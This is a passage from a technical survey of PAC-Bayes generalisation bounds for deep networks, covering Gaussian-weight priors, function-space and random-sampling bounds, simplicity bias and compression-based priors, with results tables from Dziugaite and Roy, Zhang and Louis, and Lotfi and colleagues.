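Write K for KL(Q||P) and L for ln(2√n/δ). The ordinary theorem, with P as its prior, limits the gap for Q to √((K + L)/(2n)). It also limits the gap for P to √(L/(2n)), because P is a permitted posterior with a KL term of zero. Since KL(P||Q) is never negative, K is at most τ times the sum of these two limits, and solving for K gives

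K ≤ τ√(2L/n) + τ²/(2n).

For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and τ = 1,000, this is 91 nats. The version quoted by Dziugaite and Roy, which has L in place of √L, gave 167 nats. With 91 nats and a training error of 10%, the binary KL form limits the true error to 14.7%, close to Catoni's figure.

Localisation sometimes helps only a little. Catoni gives a case with 1,000 training examples, a lowest training error of 20% and 99% confidence, in which the Gibbs posterior's training error exceeds the lowest by at most 10/λ. At λ = 693, the localised bound is 33.2%, while Catoni's ordinary bound for the same posterior is 35.5%. Catoni expects localised bounds to be smaller only when the sample is large compared with the complexity of the models. The simple high-probability version also requires β to be less than 0.48n, which is below the value at which the network in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment began to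 memorise random labels.

### Only the spread of training errors matters

For many PAC-Bayes bounds, the smallest value over all posteriors depends only on how training error is distributed under the prior. *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) proves this for bounds that use only the posterior's average training error and a divergence such as the KL term, including Catoni's simplest bound and the square-root and binary KL forms. To find the distribution of training error, one would draw many models from the prior, measure the error of each on the training data and plot a histogram.

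The proof uses the convexity of the KL divergence. Suppose two models have the same training error but different ratios of posterior to prior probability. Making the ratios equal, while keeping the models' total posterior probability fixed, leaves the average training error unchanged and reduces the KL term. The best posterior therefore reweights models by their training error alone, as the Gibbs posterior does. The architecture, the number of parameters and the arrangement of good models in weight space affect the bound only through the histogram.

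Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove that if, at every error level, one prior gives at least as much probability as another to the models with error below that level, then the first prior's best bound is at least as small as the second's.

The average training error under the prior is a poor guide, as an example with just two models shows. On a sample of 500, one model makes no mistakes and the other is wrong half the time, and the prior gives each probability 1/2. In the notation used here, Catoni's simplest bound with λ = 100 and δ = 0.05 is then

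(ln 2 + ln 20)/100 + 100/(8 × 500) = 0.062.

The average training error under this prior is 25%. A prior that puts all its probability on one model with a training error of 10% has a lower average error but a larger bound, 0.155. Giving half of the prior to a bad model adds only ln 2 nats, whereas the second prior puts no probability on any model with a training error below 10%.

The theorem implies that a prior chosen only for mathematical convenience can make even the best bound vacuous. Suppose a learner trains on a set of photographs, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. If the histogram of training errors under the prior is the same in both cases, the best bound is the same too. A valid bound must almost always be vacuous for random labels, so it is vacuous for the correct labels as well. A useful bound needs a prior under which low training errors are more common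 with the correct labels than with random ones.

The result also helps to explain why the KL term need not grow with the size of a network. For the best posterior, the term equals the divergence between two distributions of a single number, the training error. Experimenters were surprised to find smaller KL terms for larger networks. Their priors were already trained on part of the data, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that the larger networks had lower errors under the prior, so there was less to gain by moving the posterior away from it. This explanation is only approximate, because the experiments restricted the posterior to a convenient family, while the theorem allows any posterior.

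Bounds that also use the variance of the loss fall outside the theorem.

### How much probability a good certificate needs

Picard-Weibel and colleagues use the theorem to derive a minimum requirement on the prior. Suppose a prior gives probability m to models with zero training error, and all its other models are too inaccurate to affect the bound. With the best choice of λ, Catoni's simplest bound is then √(ln(1/(mδ))/(2n)). For the bound to be at most G, m must be at least e^(−2nG²)/δ.

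For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, m must be about 5 × 10^(−11) to certify an error of 1.5% at 96.5% confidence. Picard-Weibel and colleagues allow for models that are good but not perfect, and prove that the prior must put more than 5.3 × 10^(−12) of its probability on models with a training error below about 1.65%. Their numerical calculations suggest a stricter condition, a probability of 5.3 × 10^(−11) on models with a training error below 1%.

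These numbers are tiny, but a prior that knows nothing about digits can easily miss them. If a model guesses the label of every image independently, the chance of an error below 1.65% is less than 10^(−50,000). Picard-Weibel and colleagues then consider a far more generous case, in which the prior already groups the images perfectly and only has to name the groups:

- With ten groups, one per digit, and the ten names assigned in random order, the chance of getting them all right is 1 in 10!, or 2.8 × 10^(−7), which is enough.
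- With 20 equal groups, two per digit, and a random digit for each, a single wrong name already means an error of 5%. All 20 must be right, which has probability 10^(−20).
- With 100 groups, the chance of an error below 1.5% is less than 5 × 10^(−96).

In this setting, the requirement means that the prior can leave at most about 11 independent choices among ten digits to chance. The paper acknowledges that the example is pessimistic in treating two groups of sevens as no more alike than a group of sevens and a group of twos. A prior that tends to give similar images the same label would do better, but it would no longer be uninformed.

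The thresholds themselves apply only to Catoni's simplest bound, which is loose when the training error is near zero. Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect tighter bounds to ask for less, without calculating how much. The binary KL form asks for very much less. With zero training error, it certifies 1.5% whenever

KL(Q||P) ≤ 60,000 × ln(1/0.985) − ln(2√60,000/0.035) = 897 nats,

so a probability of about 10^(−390) on perfect models is enough. If the best models have a training error of 1%, it takes about 10^(−21). The priors with 20 and with 100 groups would then both pass, and the prior could leave as many as 389 choices among ten digits to chance. Independent guessing on every image still fails by tens of thousands of orders of magnitude.

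Some priors over real networks are also this uninformative. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that the output of a very wide and very deep fully connected network hardly depends on the input when its weights are drawn at random from suitably scaled Gaussians. Training the prior on part of the data makes the requirement easy to meet, but they find that an ordinary test-set bound is then usually tighter.

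### How the cost grows with the sample

The prior probability near the best models also determines how fast the bound improves with more data. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, Wang and Yang (2026) bound the excess error of a Gibbs posterior (its true error minus that of the best model). With n training examples, their bound is −ln(Z)/n up to a constant factor, where Z is the prior average of e^(−cn·excess error) over models and c is a constant. Only models with an excess error of about 1/n or less contribute much to Z, so −ln Z is roughly ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of those models.

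In a simple model with d parameters and a single best setting, excess error grows with the square of the distance from that setting. The models with excess error below 1/n fill a ball of radius about 1/√n, whose prior probability shrinks like n^(−d/2). The resulting penalty is (d/2)·ln n nats, the same as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing statistical models.

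Neural networks are different because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose the prior makes two weights a and b independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the excess error is a²b², as when a network multiplies its input by both weights and the right output is zero. Any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal. The prior probability that the excess error is at most 0.0001 is 0.056, which gives a KL term of 2.9 nats. If the excess error were a² + b², with a single best setting, the probability would be 0.00008 and the KL term 9.5 nats.

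Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures this effect with the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), the exponent that replaces d/2 and never exceeds it. Averaging (excess error)^s over the prior gives a function of s, and the RLCT is minus the largest pole of that function. When the excess error is a²b², the average is 1/(2s+1)², so the RLCT is 1/2, whereas d/2 is 1.

Wang and Yang prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average excess error under the Gibbs posterior is at most a constant times

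(RLCT·ln n + ln(2/δ) + C)/n,

where C does not depend on n. The result requires the fluctuations of the excess loss to be small when its average is small. They verify this for the squared loss with bounded predictions and well-behaved noise, and for the logistic loss when no label is close to certain.

For networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the RLCT is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If that network has 1,000 parameters, the leading term is at most 500·ln n, even if the trained network has a million. This assumes that a small network computes the true function exactly, which is unlikely for photographs or text.

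Any positive, continuous prior density gives the same guarantee for the leading term, so the shape of the prior affects only the constant C, which can be much larger than the leading term. Wang and Yang also study recovering a large matrix from noisy entries by writing it as the product of two thinner matrices. For a 1,000 × 50 matrix of rank 2 and factors with an inner dimension of 10, their formula gives an RLCT of 1,240, while half the number of parameters is 5,250. With 10,000 observations, the leading term is about 11,400, but the order of magnitude they give for C is 10² × 1,050 times a logarithm, which is over 100,000. The theorem therefore gives the bound's scaling with n but not a certificate.

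A prior can be useful without singling out the best model. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a rule that minimises n times the entropy of the training error plus a weighted KL term. They bound the difference between its expected true error and that of any fixed distribution over models, which they call a competitor. The prior enters this bound only through the KL divergence from the competitor to the prior, so it can spread its remaining probability over bad models that the competitor never uses without affecting the guarantee.

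The weight on the KL term must grow with the sample size, ideally about as fast as √n. With a weight of 1, which corresponds to a form of Bayesian inference, the rule can overfit however large the sample is. In some problems, a competitor within 10 bits of the prior has an error of 10%, but the rule's error approaches 28% as the sample grows.

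## How well do Gaussian priors over network weights work?

A Gaussian prior gives each network weight a bell-shaped distribution, with a centre and spread fixed before anyone sees the data. These priors produced the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples, but the bounds were five to six times the error on held-out images. Gaussian priors are popular because the KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. Their main drawback is that this formula compares weights, although very different weights can compute the same function.

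### Distance and precision

Let the prior over d weights have mean vector μ_P and covariance matrix Σ_P, and let the posterior have μ_Q and Σ_Q. Then

KL(Q||P) = ½ [ (μ_Q − μ_P)ᵀ Σ_P⁻¹ (μ_Q − μ_P) + tr(Σ_P⁻¹ Σ_Q) − d + ln(det Σ_P / det Σ_Q) ].

Most bounds for neural networks treat the weights as independent under both distributions, and the KL term is then a sum over weights. If a weight has centre w₀ and variance λ under the prior, and centre w and variance s under the posterior, it adds

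½ [ (w − w₀)²/λ + s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ) ].

The term containing (w − w₀)² grows as the weight moves away from the prior's centre. The rest depends only on the spreads s and λ, and is zero when they are equal.

If every variance equals σ², the KL term is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². The table shows the effect of σ when the squared distance is 100, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05.

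| σ | KL term (nats) | Margin, square-root form | Limit on true error if training error is zero, binary KL form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.41 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.20 | 8.0% |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 0.10 | 2.1% |
| 0.4 | 313 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

Doubling σ divides the KL term by four and halves the margin. But the posterior has the same σ, so this also doubles the noise on every weight, which raises the training error r(Q).

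The noise is large even for small σ. In a network with 500,000 weights and σ = 0.1, the noise vector typically has length √(500,000 × 0.01) ≈ 71, while training moved the weights a distance of only 10. The training error can stay low only if most directions in weight space barely affect the network's output.

The posterior can put less noise on the weights that matter most. Cutting a weight's standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's adds 1.8 nats to the KL term, so 1,000 such weights add 1,800 nats and a million add 1.8 million. A weight that keeps the prior's mean and standard deviation adds nothing. The KL term therefore depends on how many weights need precise values, and not directly on the size of the network.

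### The first useful bounds for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied this to networks with up to 2.4 million weights. They trained each network on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of examples.

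Their prior was a Gaussian centred at the network's random initial weights, with the same variance λ for every weight. They chose λ from a fixed grid after training, so they had to split the bound's failure probability among the grid values. This adds about 12 nats to the bound's complexity term at the λ where they started their search.

The posterior had a separate centre and variance for each weight. Starting from the trained network, Dziugaite and Roy adjusted these by gradient descent on the bound, with a smooth function in place of the error rate. At each step they added new random noise to the weights, measured the loss of the perturbed network, and moved the centres and variances to reduce the loss plus the square-root margin.

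John Langford and Rich Caruana had used a similar method in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. They tested how far they could move each weight before the training error rose by about one percentage point, and used that distance to set the noise. In a large network, a single weight often has a negligible effect on the error, so testing weights one at a time cannot show how much noise can be added to all of them together.

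The average training error of the posterior has no formula either. Dziugaite and Roy estimated it from 150,000 networks drawn at random from the posterior, and allowed an extra 1% probability of failure for the estimate.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error after SGD | Training error of posterior | Test error of posterior | KL term (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
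| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

*Results from Dziugaite and Roy. The bounds hold with probability 96.5%.*

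SGD had reduced the training error to 0.2% or less, so the noise raised it by more than two percentage points, but it also made the KL term small enough for a useful bound. In the smallest one-layer network, the KL term averaged 0.011 nats per weight, so nearly all the weights must have kept almost exactly the prior's distribution. With two hidden layers, increasing the number of weights sevenfold raised the KL term by only half.

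Older theory gave no useful bounds for these networks. Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) bounds are useful only when there are at least as many training examples as the network's VC dimension, and the best known upper limits on that dimension were between 26 million and 187 million. Dziugaite and Roy also tried a bound based on the size of the weights, but it became vacuous before SGD had finished its first pass through the training data.

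The guarantee covers the noisy network, not the one that SGD produced. Dziugaite and Roy found that the SGD weights were closer to the posterior's centre, relative to its spread, than any of 10,000 random draws. This suggests that the SGD network is not unusual among networks drawn from the posterior, but it does not bound the SGD network's error.

The row with random labels also shows that the optimiser doesn't always find the smallest bound. If the posterior had stayed at the prior, the KL term would have been zero and the training error about 50%, so the bound would have been just above 50%. The optimiser instead ended with a KL term of about 200,000 nats.

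### Why the initial weights make a better centre than zero

Langford and Caruana centred their prior at zero, which seems the natural choice without any information about the weights. Dziugaite and Roy found that centring it at the random initial weights gave much better bounds.

One reason is that training leaves many weights near their starting values. In the network with a single layer of 600 units, the initial weights have a standard deviation of about 0.035. Suppose the noise and the prior both have a standard deviation of 0.05, the prior's value at the start of the search. A weight that training never moved then adds nothing to the KL divergence if the prior is centred at the initial weights. If the prior is centred at zero, 471,000 such weights add about 117,000 nats. Widening the prior to its best value reduces this only to about 95,000, still far too much for a sample of 55,000.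 The optimiser could reduce the total by shrinking weights that the network doesn't need, but the trained network may rely on many of them.

Dziugaite and Roy give another reason. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent orderings, or about e^3,242. A zero-centred prior treats all these orderings alike. Random initialisation picks one, and if training doesn't swap the units' roles, the trained network keeps that ordering.

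There is also an argument for centring the prior at zero. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that minimising the size of a network's weights already acts as a strong prior for algorithmically simple functions. A zero-centred Gaussian prior also favours such functions, because its KL term grows with the squared size of the weights. But this helps only if the trained network's weights are small for the function it computes, and SGD from a random start need not find such weights.

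### Different weights, same function

Many networks use ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's predictions, but it can change the KL term. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one hidden unit and two weights. The prior for each weight is a standard Gaussian, and the posterior for each has mean 1 and variance 1, so the KL term is 1 nat. After rescaling by 10, the incoming weight has mean 10 and variance 100, the outgoing weight has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, and the KL term is 99 nats. Larger factors can make the KL term arbitrarily large, although the distribution over functions stays the same.

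Training can cause the same problem. In many networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the trained weights by a constant leaves the function unchanged. Zhang and Louis (2025) prove in *Position* that two different training schedules for such a network can produce the same function at every step, even though the weights grow exponentially under one of them. In their MNIST experiment, several quantities based on Gaussian PAC-Bayes bounds rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error barely changed.

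The proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem uses only the errors of the models, so we can treat two weight settings with the same function as a single model. Aladrah and Anselmi (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces*, write the KL term over weights as a sum of two parts:

KL over weights = KL over functions + average KL within each function.

The last part compares how the prior and the posterior divide their probability among the weight settings that compute the same function. It is never negative, so the KL term over functions is never larger than the KL term over weights. The training error is the same in both cases, so the bound over functions is at least as tight as the bound over weights.

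The KL term between distributions over functions is hard to compute. For a ReLU network, Rouchouse and colleagues describe the function by the products of weights along each path from input to output, together with the signs of the weights. Products of Gaussian weights are not Gaussian, and paths that share a weight are not independent, so the KL term has no usable formula. The orderings of hidden units are equally hard to handle. Dziugaite and Roy prove that if the prior treats all the orderings alike, averaging the posterior over them reduces the KL term by at most the logarithm of their number. For a layer of 600 units, the reduction is at most 3,242 nats, which is large compared with the 5,144 in the table, but calculating it would involve a mixture of 600! distributions.

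Rouchouse and colleagues instead search for the rescaling of the hidden units that minimizes the ordinary KL term. They only need to rescale the posterior, so the prior stays fixed and the bound remains valid. For Gaussian priors centred at zero, they prove that there is a single best rescaling and that adjusting one unit at a time converges to it.

They tested the method on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a network with 5.2 million weights that correctly classified 86% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The KL term typically fell by about three quarters and the bound by about half, which made some vacuous bounds useful. The convergence theorem doesn't cover a prior centred at the initial weights, which Dziugaite and Roy found to be the better choice.

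Working with functions still requires choosing a prior over them. Aladrah and Anselmi propose starting from a neutral prior P₀ and multiplying the probability of each function by e^(−L), where L is derived from the volume of equivalent weight settings and does not depend on the data. This adds the average of L under the posterior plus ln Z to the KL term, where Z is the average of e^(−L) under P₀. The added amount can be positive or negative.

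On a regression problem in which each coefficient was the product of two weights, this approach reduced the mean KL term by 41% and the bound by 21%. An experiment on attention, the mechanism transformer networks use to relate parts of their input, showed a smaller improvement that depended on the scale of the prior.

### The probability that a random network fits the labels

Suppose a learner keeps drawing random weights from the prior until a network fits every training label. The final network is a draw from the prior restricted to networks that fit. As the previous section showed, the KL term for this posterior is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that one random network fits all the labels. Every weight setting that fits the labels contributes to p, so redundancy among weights no longer increases the KL term.

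Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis turned this into a bound for neural networks in 2020. Zhang and Louis state it for two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, and at least 1 − γ over the draw of the network h,

−ln(1 − R(h)) < [ ln(1/p) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n − 1).

With n = 10,000 and δ = γ = 0.05, the limits are nearly the same as those in the previous section for a single model with prior probability p and no training errors. Each network gives exactly one labelling of the training inputs, so the average prior probability of a random labelling is 2^(−10,000). At that probability, the limit is no better than guessing.

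These probabilities are too small to estimate by sampling. As the layers of a random network become wider, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, known as a Gaussian process. Valle-Pérez and Louis used this distribution to approximate p. The result describes an infinitely wide network, so it is not a certificate for the trained finite network.

Zhang and Louis compared this bound with quantities computed from trained weights, including the expression in a PAC-Bayes bound with a Gaussian prior centred at zero. They trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The test errors differed clearly across the three datasets and fell at different rates as the training set grew, but the Gaussian expression was nearly identical for all three. The bound based on p ranked the datasets correctly and followed the different rates, though Zhang and Louis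 had to use two-class versions of the datasets to compute it.

They also rearranged the pixels of MNIST images. A fully connected network's architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours, so applying the same rearrangement to every image should make no difference to the network.

| Network | Pixels | Test error | Bound based on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | about 3% | 14.2% |
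| Fully connected | Same rearrangement throughout | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Independent random rearrangements | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Same rearrangement throughout | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Independent random rearrangements | 44–46% | 50.4% |

*Results from Zhang and Louis. The ranges cover different optimisers and stopping rules.*

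ResNet-50 uses the positions of pixels, so even rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way made the task harder, which raised the bound. The bound was still several times the test error whenever the network could learn the task.

The bound depends only on the architecture and the data, so it is the same for every optimiser. Zhang and Louis regard this as a strength when changes in training do not affect the test error, but it also means the bound cannot explain why one training method works better than another. Because the bound relies on a Gaussian process, it does not capture feature learning, in which a network builds new internal representations from the data.

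### Do random networks favour simple functions?

The probability p can be large enough for a useful bound only if random networks produce functions like the true one far more often than chance. For example, there are 2^128 yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. If all were equally likely, the KL term for any one of them would be 89 nats. If a function with a 20-bit description had probability 2^(−20), its KL term would be 14 nats.

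Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported such a bias for fully connected ReLU networks on problems of this kind. When they drew the weights at random, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2 to the minus its complexity, which they estimated with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. The result hardly depended on the distribution of the weights.

Later work found the same tendency in other settings. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews several examples, including a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, in which probabilities fell approximately exponentially with complexity. When Mingard and colleagues changed the random networks so that they behaved chaotically, the bias weakened and the networks generalised worse.

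Even if random networks are biased towards simple functions, they may not generalise as well as trained ones. In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed the "volume hypothesis", which holds that most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, so SGD succeeds mainly because it is likely to land on one of them. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein tested this by drawing random weights until a network fitted the data, and found that these networks did worse than those trained with SGD. But if a random network fits the data with probability p, the method takes 1/p draws on average, which limited them to two classes and at most 32 examples. In 2026, Entao Yang and colleagues used a technique from molecular simulation on larger training sets and often found that randomly drawn networks that fitted the data did better than trained ones, although in one of their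 examples the advantage disappeared for wide networks.

Pakman and colleagues studied samples in between, with networks of 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often, until it visits all of them about equally. The corrections that even out the visits give the number of weight settings with each combination. Some runs took more than 600 hours. The table shows the most common test accuracy among settings of their base network that fit all the training data, which random sampling would almost always find.

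| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

*Test accuracies from Pakman and colleagues. The last column divides the error rate of random sampling by that of gradient descent.*

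Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the sample grows, which would reconcile the earlier results. The gap in accuracy shrank from 30 images to 600, but between 300 and 600 it widened in four of their twelve comparisons. On MNIST, the base network's error rate under random sampling also grew relative to its error rate under gradient descent. Even the largest sample was a hundredth of the full MNIST training set.

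These experiments bear directly on the bound based on p, because it covers exactly the networks that random sampling finds. If gradient descent finds better networks than random sampling does, the bound does not account for the improvement. A different posterior could concentrate on the better networks, but it would have a larger KL term.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects to calling this bias a general preference for simplicity. It argues that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so favours what is simple by that measure. On this view, the experiments show which functions a particular kind of network favours, but they don't link that preference to a universal standard of simplicity. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior weights functions by the lengths of the programs that compute them. No computer can determine these lengths exactly, and Valle-Pérez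 and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity as a stand-in for them.

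## What does a prior that favours compressible models encode?

A compression prior favours models with a short description under a particular compression scheme, which must be chosen before the data are seen. The bound is small if the trained model fits the data and compresses well. Such priors have given useful bounds for ImageNet classifiers and for a language model with 70 billion weights. Zhang and Louis object that these bounds may describe the compression scheme better than the network.

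### How a code defines a prior

A code gives each model its own string of bits, called a codeword. The code is prefix-free if no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where a codeword ends. In 1949 Leon Kraft proved that if model h has a codeword of L(h) bits, then

Σ 2^(−L(h)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all models. To see why, flip a fair coin again and again and write down the results as bits. The chance that the sequence begins with a given codeword is 2^(−L(h)). No sequence can begin with two different codewords, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. The chances therefore add up to at most 1.

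Any prefix-free code gives a prior in which model h has probability 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length of its codeword in bits. If these probabilities sum to less than 1, dividing them by their sum only raises them. The KL term for a posterior that puts all its mass on h is then at most L(h)·ln 2. Conversely, any prior P gives a prefix-free code in which model h takes log₂(1/P(h)) bits, rounded up. For example, four models with prior probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111.

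Ordinary computer files are not prefix-free, because one file can be the beginning of a longer one. The usual remedy is to state the file's length first. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) uses 72 bits for the length, which is enough for any file up to 2^64 bytes. With the weights 1/(j(j+1)) that Seldin recommends for infinite lists, encoding the length of a 4,000-bit file takes only 24 bits.

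### The universal prior

Solomonoff's universal prior applies the same rule with programs as the codewords. It gives model h the probability 2^(−K(h))/Z, where K(h), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs h and marks its own end. Z is the sum of 2^(−K(h)) over all models, so the probabilities add up to one. Kraft's inequality guarantees that Z is at most 1.

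K(h) is uncomputable, but a bound needs only an upper limit on it, and the length of any program that outputs h is one. If a compressor reduces a trained network to 4,000 bits, K(h) is at most 4,000 plus the bits needed to state the length and encode the decompression program. A better compressor found later can tighten the bound on the same network, because the prior has not changed.

However, the decompression program can loosen the bound considerably. With 50,000 examples, a program of 1,000 bytes would by itself produce a margin of 0.24. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, avoid this by treating the compression method as given, so that its length does not count. This is valid if they chose the method without using the training data. But the prior then favours whatever that method compresses well, so it no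 longer behaves much like the universal prior it derives from.

### What a byte costs

The table shows how much storing a single model adds to the bound when n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and δ = 0.05.

| Compressed size | KL term (nats) | Margin, square-root form | Limit on true error if training error is zero, binary KL form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bytes | 277 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
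| 500 bytes | 2,773 | 0.17 | 5.4% |
| 5,000 bytes | 27,726 | 0.53 | 43% |
| 50,000 bytes | 277,259 | 1.67 | 99.6% |

A network with 500,000 weights takes up two million bytes in the standard 32-bit format, so a useful bound requires compressing it by a factor of at least several hundred.

A prior that favours compressible models gives no useful bound for a model that memorises random labels. Labels drawn at random from ten classes carry log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits each, or about 166,000 bits for 50,000 images. Lotfi and colleagues point out that almost no such list of labels has a much shorter description. A model that reproduces the list is itself a description of it, so the model needs about 166,000 bits too. At that length, the binary KL form of the bound limits the true error only to 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

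### Where the preference is written down

Lotfi and colleagues start from random initial weights θ₀ and allow training to change them only along d random directions:

θ = θ₀ + Pw.

The columns of the matrix P are the directions, and training adjusts only the d numbers in w. A random seed regenerates θ₀ and P, so the code only has to record w. The method rounds each entry of w to one of a few values, which it learns during training, and then applies arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common values than for rare ones.

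With d entries and L distinct values, the code takes at most about d·H + L·(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits. Here H is the average number of bits per entry after arithmetic coding, and the middle term is the space needed for the list of values and how often each occurs. For d = 2,000, seven values and H = 1.5, the total is about 3,190 bits, or 400 bytes. The same numbers in 32-bit format would take 8,000 bytes.

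Each part of this procedure favours some models over others. The architecture determines which functions a short w can produce, and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, gives short codes to functions that combine neighbouring pixels. The formula for θ favours networks close to the initial weights, much as Dziugaite and Roy's Gaussian prior does. The rounding and the arithmetic coding favour weights that take few distinct values, some of them much more often than others. The prior's assumptions about images are implicit in these choices, which don't settle whether models with short codes deserve to be preferred.

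Choosing one of K listed settings after seeing the data also adds log₂ K bits to the code, the same penalty as for choosing among K priors. Lotfi and colleagues count d, the number of values and the learning rate in this way. Strictly, the learning rate could be left out, because the decoder doesn't need it to reconstruct the weights and the bound covers whatever weights training produces. The decoder does need the architecture, so someone who tries 16 architectures and keeps the one with the smallest bound should add 4 bits. These additions are negligible beside codes of thousands of bits.

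### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2022

Zhou and colleagues were the first to get useful bounds by compressing standard networks. They trained LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 weights, on MNIST, then removed all but 1.5% of the weights and rounded each of the rest to one of 16 values. The compressed network took up 8.1 KB.

They reduced the compressed size further by adding noise to the weights. If a network works equally well when its weights move slightly, a code that specifies them exactly wastes bits. The saving is the entropy of Q, which the KL term already subtracts. Lotfi and colleagues interpret it as the length of a second message that the sender could transmit by choosing which sample to draw from Q. For LeNet-5, the noise reduced the effective size to 6.2 KB and gave an error bound of 46% at 95% confidence. Even with no training errors, that size would give a bound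 of about 45%.

On ImageNet, with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhou and colleagues compressed a small network designed for phones to an effective size of 350 KB. Its training error was 35%, and the bound on its test error was 96.5%. This was the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, but it was only slightly below the 99.9% error of guessing. They estimated that a network with 10% training error, 30% test error and a size of about 30 KB would have a sharp bound. For such a network, the binary KL form would give about 33%.

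Lotfi and colleagues made the codes much smaller by coding only w. They also distinguished bounds that use no other data from bounds for networks pretrained on a different dataset, where the code records only the change from the pretrained weights.

| Dataset | Compressed size, no other data | Bound, no other data | Bound after training on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 9.0% (house numbers) |
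| Fashion-MNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 28.2% (CIFAR-10) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 35.1% (ImageNet) |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 81.3% (ImageNet) |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 94.1% | – |

*Results from Lotfi and colleagues at 95% confidence. The paper's tables give 93.5% for ImageNet.*

Priors trained on part of the target dataset gave much smaller bounds, such as 16.6% on CIFAR-10, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that these bounds leave most of the learning unexplained. Only the bounds in the third column account for everything the network learned.

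The 2022 paper's main evidence that compressibility explains generalisation comes from experiments on corrupted data. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. The convolutional network had the smaller bound on CIFAR-10, but the larger bound after they shuffled the pixels. When they shuffled the labels, the bound was 100% for both networks at every value of d.

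### Language models: documents, then tokens

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Bounds are hard to obtain for these models because tokens in a document depend on one another, the models are very large, and the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, has no upper limit.

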